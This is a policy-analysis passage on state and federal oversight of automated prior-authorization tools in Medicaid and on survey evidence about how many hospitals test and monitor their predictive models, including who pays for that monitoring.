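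MACPAC can only advise, so none of these changes is binding unless CMS or the states adopt it. States could make the last change immediately because they already write the contracts. They can also require a new plan to demonstrate its software during the review held before the plan starts work. The state could then run invented requests with known answers, which would reveal the tool's errors as well as its existence.

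A state would learn little about accuracy from disclosure alone. None of the people MACPAC interviewed reported metrics specific to automated tools, so many plans may have no error rate to disclose. A contract could address this by requiring regular audits of automatic approvals and referrals and specifying the sample size.

### Federal rules and the cost of compliance

Supporters of federal rules argue that the current mix of state laws is expensive to follow. One managed care company told MACPAC that the process for approving new technology differs from state to state and takes a long time. Some states and plans also hold back from automation because a later federal rule could force them to rebuild their systems. One state proposed a federal minimum that states could add to, and several supported CMS guidance to help them improve their oversight.

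Others worry about the burden. One state that already has its own AI oversight system feared having to redo it, and another objected to a single approach for states of very different sizes. Implementing CMS-0057-F has already strained state budgets and staff. A managed care plan expects to need automation to meet the shorter deadlines for decisions, and warned that new restrictions could make them harder to meet.

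States, plans and vendors told MACPAC that people already review their denials. A national requirement for human review should therefore add little burden, though it would also change little where their accounts are accurate. A disclosure requirement would create new work for plans, but regulators would depend less on plans to volunteer the information.

The interviewees also disagreed about definitions. Some warned that treating simple algorithms like machine learning would overregulate basic tools, while advocates for patients and providers wanted if-then rules included. For monitoring, the advocates have the better case, because even a simple rule with an outdated threshold or a missing code can affect thousands of decisions. The checks can still differ, since an if-then rule doesn't need the calibration tests that a predictive model does.

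### How many manufacturers and hospitals monitor

A review of public FDA approval documents for 692 AI devices found that only 9% included a prospective study for surveillance after launch. Dolin and colleagues cite this figure as the share of FDA-registered AI tools that had a surveillance plan for the period after deployment. But a manufacturer could monitor its product without describing such a study in the approval document, or describe one and never finish it. The figure is therefore better evidence of how little manufacturers disclose than of how many monitor their products.

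The main evidence on hospitals is a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. In *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 2,562 hospitals for 2023 and 2024 and found that in 2024, 58.1% monitored their predictive models after implementation. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* gives higher figures, which appear to come from a federal analysis of the same survey.

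| Hospitals that | Huang and colleagues | Becker's Hospital Review |
|---|---|---|
| Tested models for accuracy | 70.7% | 82% |
| Tested models for bias | 56.9% | 74% |
| Monitored models after implementation | 58.1% | 79% |

Huang and colleagues' accuracy figure covers hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models. The higher figures in the other analysis may also include hospitals that evaluated only a few. This would explain why all three figures differ in the same direction, but neither source confirms it.

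Both sets of figures also seem to cover only hospitals that use predictive models. About three-quarters of hospitals had such models in Huang and colleagues' data, so the 58.1% would be about 44% of all hospitals. ONC (2025), the federal office for health information technology, reported that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. At the 2024 rate, the 79% would be about 56% of all hospitals.

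The true share is probably lower than either analysis suggests. Hospital managers were reporting on their own practices, so they had a reason to answer favourably. About 45% of hospitals did not complete the survey, and these were more often small, rural and independent. Huang and colleagues gave more weight to the responding hospitals that resembled them, but this can't correct for differences the survey didn't measure.

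The figures also don't show how well hospitals monitor, since a hospital that checks a model once a year and one that checks it every day can both answer yes. The survey covered machine learning and other predictive models, so it gives no national estimate of how many hospitals monitor their if-then alerts.

Later reviews have made the evidence look worse than it is. Conteh and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues for the claim that most of the hospitals in the 58.1% had no continuous drift detection, but that paper gives no figure for drift detection. Conteh and colleagues also report that a "majority" of hospitals, 47.4%, did not evaluate accuracy after deployment. That is less than half, and elsewhere in the review the figure refers to accuracy assessments in general.

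The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that 65% of nonfederal hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Conteh and colleagues cite the same study for the finding that only 44% tested for bias on their own patients. According to MedTech Dive, hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them locally. About four in five hospitals with models got at least some from their record system's vendor, and some of these hospitals may assume that the vendor has tested them.

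The share of hospitals unsure where their models came from rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Staff at these hospitals may not know whom to ask about a model's training data, or whether the developer has changed the model.

### Who pays, and why small hospitals and state agencies lag

Each organization generally pays for its own monitoring. A device maker can include the cost in its price, but a hospital must find staff time to check alerts, review charts and investigate alarms. A payer has a direct financial reason to look for wrong approvals, because it pays for the care. It has less reason to look for wrong denials and needless delays unless a regulator requires it, because patients and their doctors bear much of the burden.

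Small hospitals are less likely to have predictive models. In Huang and colleagues' data, 65.0% of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds had them, compared with 94.4% of those with at least 400. The gap was wider between independent hospitals (40.1%) and members of a larger health system (87.9%).

Size explains only part of this. After adjusting for other characteristics, Huang and colleagues found that the likelihood of using such models rose by 26.8 percentage points for hospitals that belonged to a health system, 20.6 for those that bought health record software from a leading vendor, and 15.2 for those that were large rather than small. A small hospital can therefore get much of the technology through a parent organization or a vendor.

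Monitoring is harder to obtain this way because much of the work is local. Auditing 60 cases a month at 12 minutes each takes 12 hours, whether the hospital has 50 beds or 500. Small hospitals also collect evidence more slowly. Detecting a fall in a sepsis model's sensitivity from 90% to 85% would take about 3,700 patients, based on the earlier figures. A hospital with 10,000 suitable patients a year would reach that number in about four and a half months, while one with 1,000 would need almost four years.

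Vendors could detect a general decline in a model's performance sooner by pooling results from all the hospitals that use it, though each hospital would still need its own counts to find a changed drug code or a lost connection. Huang and colleagues recommend technical support from vendors and health systems, and federal incentives like those that helped small and rural hospitals buy electronic records after 2009.

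State Medicaid agencies have similar problems. Some told MACPAC that they lack the time and resources to work out how to monitor automation, and that states usually look to the federal government for guidance. Several have set up boards to govern AI, but these typically review proposed uses, so a tool can be approved and then run for years without another check. Boards that aren't required by law may also have little money.

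MACPAC's recommendations include no new funding for this work. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the three recommendations addressed to the federal government would not affect direct federal spending on Medicaid. States would have to pay for closer oversight from their existing budgets, and plans would have to pay for any additional reporting. MACPAC suggests adding questions about automation to reports that plans already submit, which would keep the cost down. An agency would still need someone who can judge the quality of an audit.
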